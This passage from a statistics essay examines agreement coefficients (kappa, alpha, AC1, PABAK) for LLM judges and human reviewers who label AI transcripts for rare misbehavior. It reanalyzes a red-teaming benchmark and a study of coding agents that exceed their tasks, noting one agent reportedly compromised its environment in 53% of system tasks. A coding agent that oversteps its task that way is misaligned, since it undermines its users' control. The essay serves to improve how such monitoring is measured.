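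Command-A and Llama-3.3-70B differ by less than a percentage point in overlap, but their alphas are 0.09 and 0.51. If overlap is the average over pairs of language versions, the two published figures imply that Command-A gave its less common label (presumably "unsafe") to only about 13 of the 1,800 versions. Llama-3.3-70B gave its less common label to about 36, or 2%, so its result is very close to the running example. When Command-A used the rare label on one version of a response, it used it on another version of the same response only about one time in ten, while Llama-3.3-70B did so about half the time. Command-A's alpha fell to 0.09 because the model rarely repeated its rare label across translations of the same response; high overlap alone does not force alpha that low.

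When judging whether responses to advice queries were refusals, Command-A had an overlap of 99.89% and an alpha of 0.00. A single "yes" among 1,800 labels would produce both figures, and an alpha that depends on one label is almost no evidence about the judge.

The six judges' answers to the refusal question on the English responses also give a real example of the rare and common columns. GPT-4o-Mini almost never refused an advice query, and on those responses the judges had an overlap of 99.77% and an alpha of 0.40. On the violence queries, where refusals were common, overlap was lower, at 95.47%, but alpha was 0.90. The judges and the question were the same in both cases.

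The judges' overlap in English on whether the advice was safe was 73.77%, and alpha was −0.04. Rarity does not explain that result. Much of the disagreement came from Claude-Haiku-4.5, which labeled responses unsafe when the other judges labeled them safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that different models do not share a definition of safety.

They interpret high overlap with low alpha differently at the start of the paper and at the end. When they explain their method, they warn that prevalence may deflate kappa and alpha even when judges often match, and say that raw agreement helps distinguish inconsistent judging from an artifact of the metric. When they discuss the results, they treat raw agreement as the misleading figure. They write that high overlap with very low alpha "reflects label prevalence rather than genuine evaluation reliability", and that only a high value on both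 measures shows that a judge is reliable.

Both statements are defensible, but Command-A's advice labels are not enough to support the second if it means that the judge is unreliable. Thirteen unusual labels are too few to show whether Command-A can recognize unsafe advice, and without human labels nobody knows how many of the responses were unsafe. The 98.67% agreement is equally weak evidence of reliability, since a judge that called every response safe, as GPT-4o-Mini may have done, would have scored 100%. The violence queries provide slightly more evidence. Command-A's alpha on the safety question there was 0.37, while the other five judges ranged from 0.50 to 0.80, which makes it more likely that its safety verdicts vary with language.

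The researchers found a shift of this kind when they read some of Gemini-2.5-Flash's verdicts by hand. The judge labeled the Hindi version of one response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labeled the English original safe, though it lacked the same warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that studies of LLM judges report both raw agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient.

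## Positive agreement and negative agreement

In the running example, reviewers A and B each flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and they both flag 10 of the same transcripts. Raw agreement hides this overlap because it also counts the 970 transcripts that neither reviewer flags. Positive and negative agreement measure agreement on the "yes" and "no" labels separately.

### The two rates

Positive agreement is twice the shared flags divided by all flags from both reviewers. Negative agreement is the same ratio for "no" labels. In the running example:

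- Positive agreement is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50.
- Negative agreement is 2 × 970 / (980 + 980) = 0.99.

If we pick one of the 40 flags at random, there is a 50% chance that the other reviewer flagged the same transcript. If we pick one of the 1,960 "no" labels at random, there is a 99% chance that the other reviewer also answered "no".

Raw agreement is a weighted average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the shares of positive and negative labels (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). Here that is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.98. Positive agreement has a weight of only 2%, so it barely affects raw agreement.

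Some studies use the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of transcripts both reviewers flagged by the number at least one reviewer flagged. In the running example it is 10/30, or 0.33. The Jaccard coefficient and positive agreement can each be calculated from the other, but the Jaccard coefficient is lower whenever the reviewers agree on some flags and disagree on others. Vanbelle and colleagues mention an earlier author who called the Jaccard coefficient "the proportion of agreement", so it is worth checking which ratio a study reports.

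### The case for reporting both

Cicchetti and Feinstein intended positive and negative agreement to address kappa's paradoxes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares the two rates to sensitivity and specificity, and adds that researchers often don't report several indices together.

Positive and negative agreement together show which label has low agreement, which kappa alone does not. In the ophthalmology example, where kappa was 0.18, the two examiners' agreement was 104/111, or 0.94, on "breeding yes" and 2/9, or 0.22, on "breeding no".

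Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, thought Cicchetti and Feinstein were asking too much of a summary coefficient. He argued that such coefficients are meant to give a broad picture, and that a researcher with a question about one category should calculate a statistic for that category. His argument is more a reason to report positive and negative agreement beside a summary coefficient than an objection to them.

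A comparison by Gwet shows why positive and negative agreement are useful. In two invented experiments, two raters agree on 80 of 100 subjects. Each rater gives 50 positive ratings in the first experiment and 80 in the second, and kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.375. Positive and negative agreement are both 0.80 in the first experiment. In the second, positive agreement rises to 0.875, but negative agreement falls to 0.50 because the raters share only 10 of the 20 negative ratings each gives. Gwet saw no apparent reason why both tables should not yield high agreement, but the drop in kappa reflects a real difference in how well the raters agree on negative ratings, which are the less common rating in the second experiment.

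Positive agreement is only partly comparable to sensitivity and specificity because, like kappa, it changes with prevalence. The next table again uses the two illustrative reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.98 and independent errors.

| Prevalence | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
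| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Positive agreement falls from 0.78 to 0.05 even though the reviewers are equally skilled throughout. Reporting positive and negative agreement separately does not remove the effect of prevalence. For a rare behavior, nearly all of that effect appears in positive agreement.

### Positive agreement as an F1 score

Machine learning researchers usually compare a classifier's labels with reference labels using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (also called sensitivity). If we treat reviewer A's labels as the reference, B's precision is the shared flags divided by B's flags, and B's recall is the shared flags divided by A's flags. Their harmonic mean is twice the shared flags divided by A's flags plus B's flags, which is positive agreement. Swapping the reviewers only swaps precision and recall, so F1 is the same whichever reviewer is the reference.

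An LLM judge's F1 against human labels is therefore also the positive agreement between the judge and the humans, as long as the F1 is for the "yes" label and not an average over both labels.

Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, recommended F1, which equals positive agreement, for tasks with no well-defined number of negative cases. When experts mark relevant phrases in a text, for example, the number of unmarked phrases is undefined, so kappa can't be calculated. Positive agreement can be, because it uses only the marked phrases. The same would apply to reviewers who highlight deceptive passages instead of labeling whole transcripts. They also showed that kappa approaches positive agreement as the number of negative cases grows.

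### Correcting for chance gives kappa

A common objection is that neither rate corrects for chance. Two reviewers who each flag half of all transcripts at random will have a positive agreement of about 0.50, the same as A and B. If they each flag 2% at random, it will be about 0.02. A positive agreement of 0.50 is therefore far better than chance when reviewers flag 2% of transcripts, but no better than chance when they flag half.

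*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of many coefficients like kappa, makes a related criticism of F1, which ignores shared "no" labels and is zero when reviewers share no positive labels, rather than when they agree at the level of chance. The review assumes that a neutral F1 would be about 0.5 and proposes rescaling it to 2 × F1 − 1 so that the neutral value becomes zero. This makes the problem worse for rare labels. A and B would score 0 even though they share 10 flags and would share only 0.4 on average if they flagged at random. The neutral value depends on how often the reviewers flag, so no fixed rescaling can work.

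Cohen's chance correction for raw agreement also gives kappa exactly when applied to positive agreement. Let *a* and *b* be the two reviewers' flag rates, *m* their average, and *s* the share of transcripts that both reviewers flag.

1. Positive agreement is s/m. If the reviewers kept their flag rates but placed their flags at random, they would both flag a share ab of the transcripts, so positive agreement by chance is ab/m.
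2. The corrected value is (s/m − ab/m) / (1 − ab/m). Multiplying top and bottom by m gives (s − ab) / (m − ab).
3. The reviewers disagree on a share a + b − 2s of the transcripts, which is 2m − 2s. Raw agreement is therefore 1 − 2m + 2s. By the same reasoning, chance agreement is 1 − 2m + 2ab.
4. Kappa is raw agreement minus chance agreement, or 2(s − ab), divided by one minus chance agreement, or 2(m − ab). The 2s cancel, leaving (s − ab) / (m − ab), the same as in step 2.

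Correcting negative agreement in this way also gives kappa. In the running example, raw agreement is 0.98, positive agreement is 0.50 and negative agreement is 0.99, but all three become 0.49 after the correction.

In an example of the calculation with unequal rates from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings. One calls 6 abnormal, and the other calls those 6 and 3 more abnormal. Positive agreement is 0.80. The value expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 / 0.375 = 0.36, so the corrected value is (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.69, which is the kappa they report.

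When both reviewers flag at the same rate p, positive agreement by chance is simply p, and the formula becomes

kappa = (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p)

For A and B, kappa is (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.49. A positive agreement of 0.50 corresponds to a kappa of 0 when each reviewer flags half of the transcripts, 0.44 when each flags 10%, and 0.4995 when each flags 0.1%. The chance correction is very small for rare labels because two reviewers who rarely flag transcripts will hardly ever flag the same one by chance.

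A low kappa on a rare label therefore always means that the reviewers share few of their flags, though it doesn't show why. For example, if each reviewer flags 2% of transcripts and kappa is 0.05, positive agreement is 0.07. The same holds when the reviewers' flag rates differ, because the chance term ab/m is never larger than the average flag rate. So on a rare label, the paradox of high agreement and low kappa can't mean, as people sometimes suggest, that the reviewers agree about the rare cases and the formula hides it.

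### Ranking studies with two numbers

Reporting two numbers also makes it harder to say which pair of reviewers agrees better. The obstetricians have higher positive agreement than A and B (0.80 versus 0.50) but lower negative agreement (0.88 versus 0.99).

Vanbelle and colleagues mention a proposal by Rogot and Goldberg to average positive and negative agreement. The sum of the two rates minus 1 equals Scott's pi. If d is the share of transcripts on which the reviewers disagree, positive agreement is 1 − d/(2m) and negative agreement is 1 − d/(2(1 − m)). Adding them and subtracting 1 gives 1 − d/(2m(1 − m)), which is pi, because 2m(1 − m) is pi's expected disagreement. For A and B, pi is 0.50 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.49. The average is therefore (1 + pi)/2, so it ranks studies exactly as pi does.

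A researcher who wants a ranking needs a single coefficient, but the obvious way of combining positive and negative agreement produces one with the prevalence effect that Cicchetti and Feinstein wanted to avoid. The two rates are therefore more useful for explaining a coefficient than for replacing it. Two AI studies from 2026 that attribute low kappas to the paradox show how much the rates can explain.

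### AdversaBench

*ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) presents an automated system for red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail. One model alters a written starting prompt to make it harder, and the system sends the result to a fairly weak target model, Llama 3.1 8B. Three LLM judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) then vote "fail" or "pass" on the response. If the judges disagree, a fourth model decides. The system makes up to five attempts for each starting prompt.

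All 45 starting prompts ended in a confirmed failure, so the rare label is "pass". Llama passed one response, and the other two judges passed three each. Raw agreement between pairs of judges was 80% to 87%, and kappa ranged from −0.05 to −0.11. Khandelwal says the kappas are low because "fail" votes dominate, and recommends treating them as a sign of prevalence, not as proof that the judges vote independently.

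The published figures are enough to work out how many responses both judges passed, but they don't fit a sample of 45. If one judge passes 1 response and another passes 3, they can disagree on at most 4, so with 45 responses they must agree on at least 41, or 91%. Khandelwal reports 87%. The figures do fit 30 responses, the size of the pilot study that preceded the full one. Disagreement on 4 of 30 responses leaves agreement on 26, or 87%, which means no response was passed by both judges.

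| Judges | Passes | Published agreement | Lowest possible with 45 items | 30 items, no shared pass | Resulting kappa | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and GPT-OSS | 1 and 3 | 87% | 91% | 26/30 = 87% | −0.053 | −0.053 |
| Llama and Qwen3 | 1 and 3 | 87% | 91% | 26/30 = 87% | −0.053 | −0.053 |
| GPT-OSS and Qwen3 | 3 and 3 | 80% | 87% | 24/30 = 80% | −0.111 | −0.111 |

With 30 items, the published agreement is also the lowest possible given how many responses each judge passed. No two judges passed the same response, so agreement on "pass" is 0 for all three pairs. Khandelwal's counts by category support this. The judges split on seven responses, five in instruction following and two in tool use, and cast seven "pass" votes in all, so in each split one judge passed the response and the other two did not.

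As Khandelwal says, the judges matched on most responses because failures were common, but the high share of failures did not force kappa below zero. If two of the three responses GPT-OSS passed had also been among the three Qwen3 passed, their kappa would have been 0.63 with the same number of "fail" votes.

The lack of any shared pass is still only weak evidence against the judges. Two judges who each place three passes at random among 30 responses will share none 72% of the time, and two good judges might also share none if the responses contained no real passes. The one example that Khandelwal prints suggests there were no real passes. The prompt asked for exactly three sentences and also a detailed explanation, the target wrote several paragraphs, and Qwen3 passed it. Since every prompt ended in a confirmed failure, the fourth model must have overruled every lone "pass".

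The design left the judges few chances to agree on a pass. The counts include only one vote per judge for each starting prompt, although the instruction-following prompts took 2.4 attempts on average to produce a failure. The agreement figures leave out the responses from the earlier attempts, many of which presumably deserved a pass. Including them would show whether the judges can recognize a correct response.

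### SWE-Misbehavior

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, for actions that go beyond their task. Most of the benchmark's 11 measures come from comparing files before and after a run, but four of them depend on an LLM judge reading the log:

- File Read: the agent failed to inspect the files it needed, or inspected others.
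- Instruction Following: the agent did not do what the user asked.
- Environment Integrity: the agent changed its environment unnecessarily, for example by installing packages.
- Resource Exhaustion: the agent used far more computing resources than the task needed.

To check the judges, three people independently labeled 200 randomly chosen runs, and the researchers compared each judge with the majority label. The table gives raw agreement and then kappa.

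| Judge | File Read | Instruction Following | Environment Integrity | Resource Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the values below zero largely to the prevalence paradox, since violations of the last two kinds are rare. They say a few disagreements on rare positive cases are enough to push observed agreement below chance.

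Rarity can't explain the low values for File Read and Instruction Following. All three judges labeled the same 200 runs and were compared with the same human labels, yet on File Read Gemini reached 0.85, Claude 0.08 and DeepSeek −0.01. Gemini's two figures imply that the less common File Read answer made up about one label in seven. A judge could therefore agree with the human majority on about 86% of runs by always giving the more common answer, without reading the logs, so the 85% that Claude and DeepSeek achieved is no better. For Instruction Following, the less common answer made up about 30% of the labels from Gemini and the human majority, which is not rare. Claude's −0.12 there means it matched the human "yes" labels less often than random labeling would.

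Do and colleagues do not publish the four counts behind each kappa, but a negative kappa limits what those counts can be for the two sparse labels. Kappa is negative only if the reviewers share fewer flags than chance would produce, which is one reviewer's flags times the other's, divided by the 200 runs. When neither reviewer flags more than 14 runs, or 7%, the chance figure is less than 1, so a negative kappa means that they shared no flags.

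Assuming that the agreement figures and the kappas come from the same labels, they determine the counts for Environment Integrity completely:

1. Claude disagreed with the human majority on 4 runs. One shared flag would have given a kappa above 0.3, so they shared none, and the 4 disagreements are all the flags that either gave. If the majority had flagged nothing, kappa would be exactly 0, and the same holds for Claude. The majority therefore flagged 1, 2 or 3 runs.
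2. Gemini disagreed with the majority on 15 runs and also shared no flag. Kappa would be −0.009 if the majority had flagged 1 run, −0.018 if it had flagged 2, and −0.025 if it had flagged 3. Only the first rounds to the published −0.01.
3. With 1 flag from the majority, DeepSeek's 52 disagreements and its kappa of −0.01 fit only if it flagged 51 runs and missed that one.

The same method gives a single solution for Resource Exhaustion.

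| | Environment Integrity: flags | Shared with human majority | Resource Exhaustion: flags | Shared with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1 | | 3 | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 14 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51 | 0 | 105 | 2 |

Positive agreement is 0 in five of the six comparisons and 0.04 in the sixth. A judge that never flagged anything would have matched the majority on 99.5% of runs for Environment Integrity and 98.5% for Resource Exhaustion, more often than any of the three judges did. Do and colleagues describe the judges' agreement with humans on both labels as strong, but they base this on raw agreement.

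The sample has only 1 and 3 human flags, too few to show whether a judge catches real violations, so the researchers are partly right to blame sparseness. The sample is more informative about the judges' own flags. Gemini flagged 14 runs for Environment Integrity, and the human majority rejected all 14. This matters because Gemini produced the benchmark's published rates, including the finding that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of system tasks.

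The human labels could be wrong instead. Do and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, and suspect that the judges lost track of these logs, but a person reading a long log can also miss a package installation. The human reviewers also had two rules that were missing from the judges' prompts. They had to count changes to files as Environment Integrity violations only if the changes affected the environment, the tests or the state of the repository, and they had to answer "no" in ambiguous cases of Resource Exhaustion. Rechecking the 14 runs that Gemini flagged and the one that the majority flagged would settle which labels were wrong, and would take far less reading than labeling another 200.

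## Gwet's AC1 and other coefficients that stay high

Some researchers who get a low kappa on a skewed label switch to a coefficient that stays high when one label dominates. The statistician Kilem Gwet developed AC1 for this situation. Reviewers A and B, who agree on 98% of 1,000 transcripts but share only half of their flags, have a kappa of 0.49 and an AC1 of 0.979. Both coefficients correct the same raw agreement with the same formula and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

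### Gwet's argument

Cohen treated every label as a possible random draw. Gwet thinks this greatly overstates how often reviewers guess. He sets out his reasoning in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a textbook chapter, and it rests on four premises:

1. Reviewers label easy items on their merits and guess only on hard ones.
2. Two reviewers agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guessed.
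3. A guess is equally likely to fall on either label.
4. When nearly all the labels are the same, reviewers guessed on few items.

It follows that chance agreement is small when one label dominates, whereas Cohen's formula makes it large.

The claim that reviewers guess only on hard items is convincing. Gwet borrows it from Grove and colleagues, who wrote in 1981 that diagnosticians classify textbook cases with little or no error and may guess on the others.

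The same researchers doubted that guesses split evenly, and suggested that a guessing diagnostician leans toward the labels they use most. Gwet answers that a reviewer who thinks one label more likely should choose it, and that such a choice is not random. When misbehavior is rare, reviewers in doubt usually answer "no", and rubrics often tell them to, as Asad and colleagues' rubric did. Oddly, Gwet's account implies that when two reviewers both answer "no" because they can't tell what happened, their agreement is not due to chance.

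The premise about skewed labels is the weakest. If reviewers guessed on every item at even odds, their labels would split about evenly, so a very uneven split shows that they didn't. But labels can also split evenly without guessing, if half of the transcripts really contain the behavior. And an uneven split doesn't show that the items were easy, since reviewers may have been unsure about many of them and answered "no" each time.

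### Deriving AC1

Gwet's AC1 estimates how often reviewers would agree if analysts could remove every item on which the reviewers agreed by chance. For a yes-or-no label, the formula follows in four steps.

1. Let *h* be the share of transcripts on which at least one reviewer guessed. Guesses match the other reviewer's label half the time, so chance agreement is h/2.
2. Removing the chance agreements leaves 1 − h/2 of the transcripts. The reviewers still agree on a share of raw agreement − h/2. AC1 is the second quantity divided by the first.
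3. Nobody can observe *h*, so Gwet estimates it from *m*, the average of the two reviewers' flag rates. He wants *h* to be 0 when all labels are the same and 1 when they split evenly. He draws a square with sides of length 1 and, inside it, a smaller square whose side is the difference between the shares of the two labels, 1 − 2m. The area outside the smaller square is 1 − (1 − 2m)², or 4m(1 − m), and this is his estimate of *h*.
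4. Chance agreement is half of that, 2m(1 − m).

For A and B, *m* is 0.02, so the formula implies that someone guessed on about 78 of the 1,000 transcripts. Chance agreement is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.979.

The quantity 2m(1 − m) has already appeared, as the expected *disagreement* in Scott's pi. With *d* for the share of transcripts on which the reviewers disagree, the two coefficients are

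pi = 1 − d / (2m(1 − m))

AC1 = 1 − d / (1 − 2m(1 − m))

Pi divides the 2% disagreement by 0.0392, while AC1 divides it by 0.9608. Because 2m(1 − m) is at most one half, AC1 always lies between 2 × raw agreement − 1 and raw agreement. If two reviewers agree on 98% of yes-or-no labels, AC1 must therefore be between 0.96 and 0.98.

Gwet's premises also imply a second way to find *h*, which gives a different answer. If reviewers always agree on items that both find easy, every disagreement involves a guess, and half of the transcripts with a guess end in disagreement. The share of transcripts with a guess should therefore be twice the disagreement rate. For A and B that is 40 transcripts instead of 78. The gap is much larger for the illustrative pair from earlier who each flagged 500 of 1,000 transcripts and agreed on 98%. Gwet's formula implies that someone guessed on all 1,000, but then the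 pair would have agreed on only about half.

### The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa

The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, removes the effect of skewed labels more directly. The analyst replaces the two agreement counts with their average, does the same for the two disagreement counts, and calculates kappa on the new table. For A and B, 10 shared flags and 970 shared "no" labels become 490 of each, and the lone flags stay at 10 each. Chance agreement is then always one half, so

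PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

For A and B this is 0.96. The researchers in the ophthalmology example evened out their examiners' shared ratings in this way.

*Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* recounts that several researchers arrived at this formula independently. It is also called Bennett's S and the G-index, among other names. PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. It equals the kappa the reviewers would get if the behavior were common and they disagreed just as often, but their disagreement rate would itself change with prevalence.

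When the labels are nearly balanced, the choice of coefficient matters little. In the textbook's fictitious table, kappa is 0.51, and AC1 and the G-index are both 0.50.

### Three tables with nearly the same AC1

The next table compares A and B with two other invented pairs of reviewers. In one pair, the reviewers never flag the same transcript. In the other, each reviewer flags 2% of transcripts at random, so the table gives the average counts expected by chance.

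| | Half of flags shared (A and B) | No flags shared | Flags placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only one reviewer flags | 10 each | 10 each | 19.6 each |
| Neither flags | 970 | 980 | 960.4 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| AC1 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

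AC1 is slightly higher for the pair with no shared flags than for A and B. The pair that never read a transcript scores only 0.02 less than A and B. Two reviewers who flag nothing have an AC1 of exactly 1, although their kappa is undefined.

How much AC1 can reveal depends on how often reviewers flag. The table below assumes that both reviewers flag at the same rate.

| Flag rate of each reviewer | AC1 if flags are random | Lowest possible AC1 |
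|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 2% | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| 5% | 0.895 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| 50% | 0.000 | −1.000 |

At a flag rate of 2%, two reviewers who never flag the same item have an AC1 of 0.958, and two who agree on every item have an AC1 of 1. An AC1 of 0.97 on such a label is therefore only about a quarter of the way from the worst possible score to the best.

Aickin's alpha, which Mikel Aickin proposed in 1990 and which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, shows which of Gwet's premises keep AC1 high when reviewers share no judgment. Like AC1, it counts chance agreement only on hard items. But it estimates from the data which labels reviewers give to hard items, instead of assuming an even split, and it expresses agreement on easy items as a share of all items. For A and B it is 0.88, well above kappa, but for the pair that flags at random it is 0. So the premise that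 reviewers guess only on hard items does not by itself keep a coefficient high in that case. AC1 stays high because it also assumes even guesses and infers difficulty from the balance of labels.

Another difficulty with using Aickin's alpha on rare labels is that the calculation can break down when a cell of the table is empty. Aickin recommended adding one imaginary item and spreading it evenly over the cells, but with flags this sparse, that item raises the result for the random pair from 0 to 0.20.

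### Objections and replies

Vach and Gerke argued in 2023 that AC1 should not replace kappa, because kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that independent reviewers would reach, while AC1 compares it with a rate of expected disagreement. At a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises and kappa falls as flag rates move away from 50%.

They also object that AC1 can be positive or negative when the two reviewers' labels have no association, whereas kappa is 0 in that case. The random pair above has an AC1 of 0.959. If one reviewer instead flags 90% of transcripts at random and the other flags 10% at random, they will agree on 18%, the average flag rate will be 50%, and AC1 will be −0.64. So comparing AC1 with 0 does not show whether the reviewers share any judgment.

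For this reason, Vach and Gerke warn against interpreting AC1 with verbal scales written for kappa. Landis and Koch's scale, for example, labels any value above 0.80 "almost perfect", which would include the agreement between the two reviewers who flag 2% of transcripts at random. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats the warning and adds that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared with each other.

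Gwet argues that independence is the wrong baseline because two reviewers who read the same transcript should give related labels, so the agreement of hypothetical independent reviewers doesn't describe anything that happened. He writes in the AgreeStat chapter that if all subjects end up in one category, "the raters must know what they are doing". That may hold for trained clinicians who examined every patient, but not for an LLM judge that answers "no" by default.

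Gwet defended AC1 most fully in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* (2013), a reply to Krippendorff, who had objected to talk of paradoxes. In Krippendorff's example, two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each finds one case, but not the same one, so they agree on 998 people. Kappa is just below zero, while AC1 is 0.998. Krippendorff thought the test was plainly unreliable. Gwet replies that raters who agree this often must get a high agreement coefficient, and that a test's ability to detect a rare trait is "an entirely different topic".

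Gwet then reverses the example so that the disease is common. Each doctor finds only one healthy person in 1,000, and both correctly identify the same 998 sick people. Kappa is still about zero, which Gwet takes as proof that the low value has nothing to do with the quality of the test. He has a point, because kappa treats the two labels the same even when only one matters, and these doctors do their main job almost perfectly. With rare misbehavior, though, the rare label is the one researchers want to find.

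AC1 also behaves more sensibly than kappa when two reviewers disagree on every transcript. AC1 is then always −1, while kappa can be close to 0. For example, kappa is −0.04 if one reviewer flags 2% of transcripts and the other flags exactly the remaining 98%. But two reviewers who both flag rarely can't come close to total disagreement.

In his reply, Gwet recommends the odds ratio rather than an agreement coefficient for testing whether an instrument detects a rare trait, which is what researchers who label transcripts for deception want to know. The odds ratio between two reviewers' labels is the product of the two agreement counts divided by the product of the two disagreement counts. It is 97 for A and B, 0 for the pair with no shared flags, and 1 for the random pair. The odds ratio therefore distinguishes three tables whose AC1 values are within 0.021 of each other.

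### Evidence from personality disorder diagnoses

Researchers have also tested the coefficients on real ratings. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, used diagnoses of 67 patients at a hospital in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Nine raters, most of them psychiatrists, worked in eight pairs. The two raters in a pair interviewed each of their patients separately, in structured interviews four to six weeks apart, and judged whether each of 12 personality disorders was present. The analysis included only the four largest pairs, which had 53 patients in total, because the other pairs had too few patients.

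Raw agreement averaged 97% over the 48 comparisons. Kappa averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0 to 1, while AC1 averaged 0.95 and ranged from 0.75 to 1. Wongpakaran and colleagues concluded that AC1 was better than kappa, mainly because it stayed close to raw agreement and changed little with prevalence.

AC1 stays close to raw agreement because its formula keeps it from falling below 2 × raw agreement − 1, so this closeness is not evidence of accuracy. The study had no independent record of who had each disorder, so it could not show which coefficient was closer to the truth. In the four comparisons with a kappa of 0, one rater diagnosed a single patient and the other diagnosed nobody. AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89, and it would have been the same if the second rater never diagnosed any disorder in any patient.

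The study handled undefined kappas generously. In ten of the 48 comparisons, neither rater diagnosed any patient, and the table gives kappa as 1.

The samples were also too small to measure a prevalence as low as 1%. Each pair saw between 8 and 19 patients, and Wongpakaran and colleagues defined prevalence as the share of patients whom both raters diagnosed. The lowest possible prevalence above zero was therefore one patient in 19, or about 5%.

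Wongpakaran and colleagues also interpreted kappa and AC1 on the same Landis and Koch scale, which Vach and Gerke later warned against. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of about 0.75 ("substantial"). The researchers presented the difference as a reason for clinicians to have more confidence in the diagnoses.

### An experiment with known answers

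Comparing coefficients with the truth requires items whose correct labels are known. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the correct answers. They built 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of ratings. The sessions varied in the number of possible labels (2, 4, 6 or 8), the difference between the two longest bars (1 to 8 pixels), and how evenly the correct answers were distributed (50:50, 75:25 or 99:1).

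The researchers arranged the bars so that people would guess only between the longest two. Two people who guess should agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so the researchers estimated true chance agreement as twice the rate at which pairs agreed on a wrong answer. They subtracted this from raw agreement to get true reliability, which averaged 0.555. The table compares the measures, and its variation column gives the share of the differences in true reliability between sessions that each measure explained.

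| | Variation explained | Average error | Average score | Average score at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | | | 0.555 | 0.560 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 0.130 | 0.685 | 0.690 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.093 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Bennett's S (PABAK for two labels) | 69% | 0.096 | 0.556 | 0.561 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 31% | 0.323 | 0.241 | 0.045 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.044 |

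These results favor AC1 over kappa and alpha, but they do not support Gwet's account of chance agreement. As the bars became harder to tell apart, true chance agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.38, while AC1's estimate of it rose only from 0.15 to 0.19. The estimate did fall as the number of labels grew, even though people rarely used the extra labels. Zhao and colleagues attribute AC1's small average error to mistaken assumptions that partly cancel out.

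The errors did not cancel on the hardest task, where the bars differed by one pixel. True reliability was 0.14, while AC1 was 0.39 and kappa was 0.02, so AC1 overstated reliability by about twice as much as kappa understated it. If reviewers find deception hard to recognize, the sessions with nearly identical bars are the closest comparison.

The definition of true reliability also favors AC1 and raw agreement. True reliability is the share of all items on which two people agreed for a reason, so in a session with a 99:1 split it consists almost entirely of agreement on the common answer. A pair that always missed the one unusual item in 100 would lose only one percentage point. This is a reasonable measure of how consistently people judge bars, but a poor measure of whether they can find rare cases.

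The 99:1 sessions are the only test in either study with a label as rare as 1%, but their raw agreement averaged 69%, far below the 98% typical when transcripts are labeled for rare behaviors. In an average session of 100 items, the raters disagreed on about 31, and at least one rater gave each of those items a rare label. Only about one item deserved such a label, so nearly all of the rare labels were mistakes. The kappa of 0.044 was therefore a better guide than the AC1 of 0.619 for anyone who planned to act on the rare labels.

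Zhao and colleagues did not tell the raters how the answers were distributed, and they suggest studying raters who have expectations about the distribution. Reviewers of AI transcripts usually know that misbehavior is rare. This may lead them to answer "no" when in doubt, which would raise raw agreement and AC1 without improving their ability to recognize the behavior.

### Two AI studies that rely on AC1

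Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and classify descriptions of AI harm in 5.7 million Reddit posts. Two people marked samples of the model's output from each stage as right or wrong. The model was usually right, so "wrong" was the rare label. An appendix gives raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for every check. Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the prevalence paradox, and conclude from raw agreement and AC1 that reliability was consistently strong.

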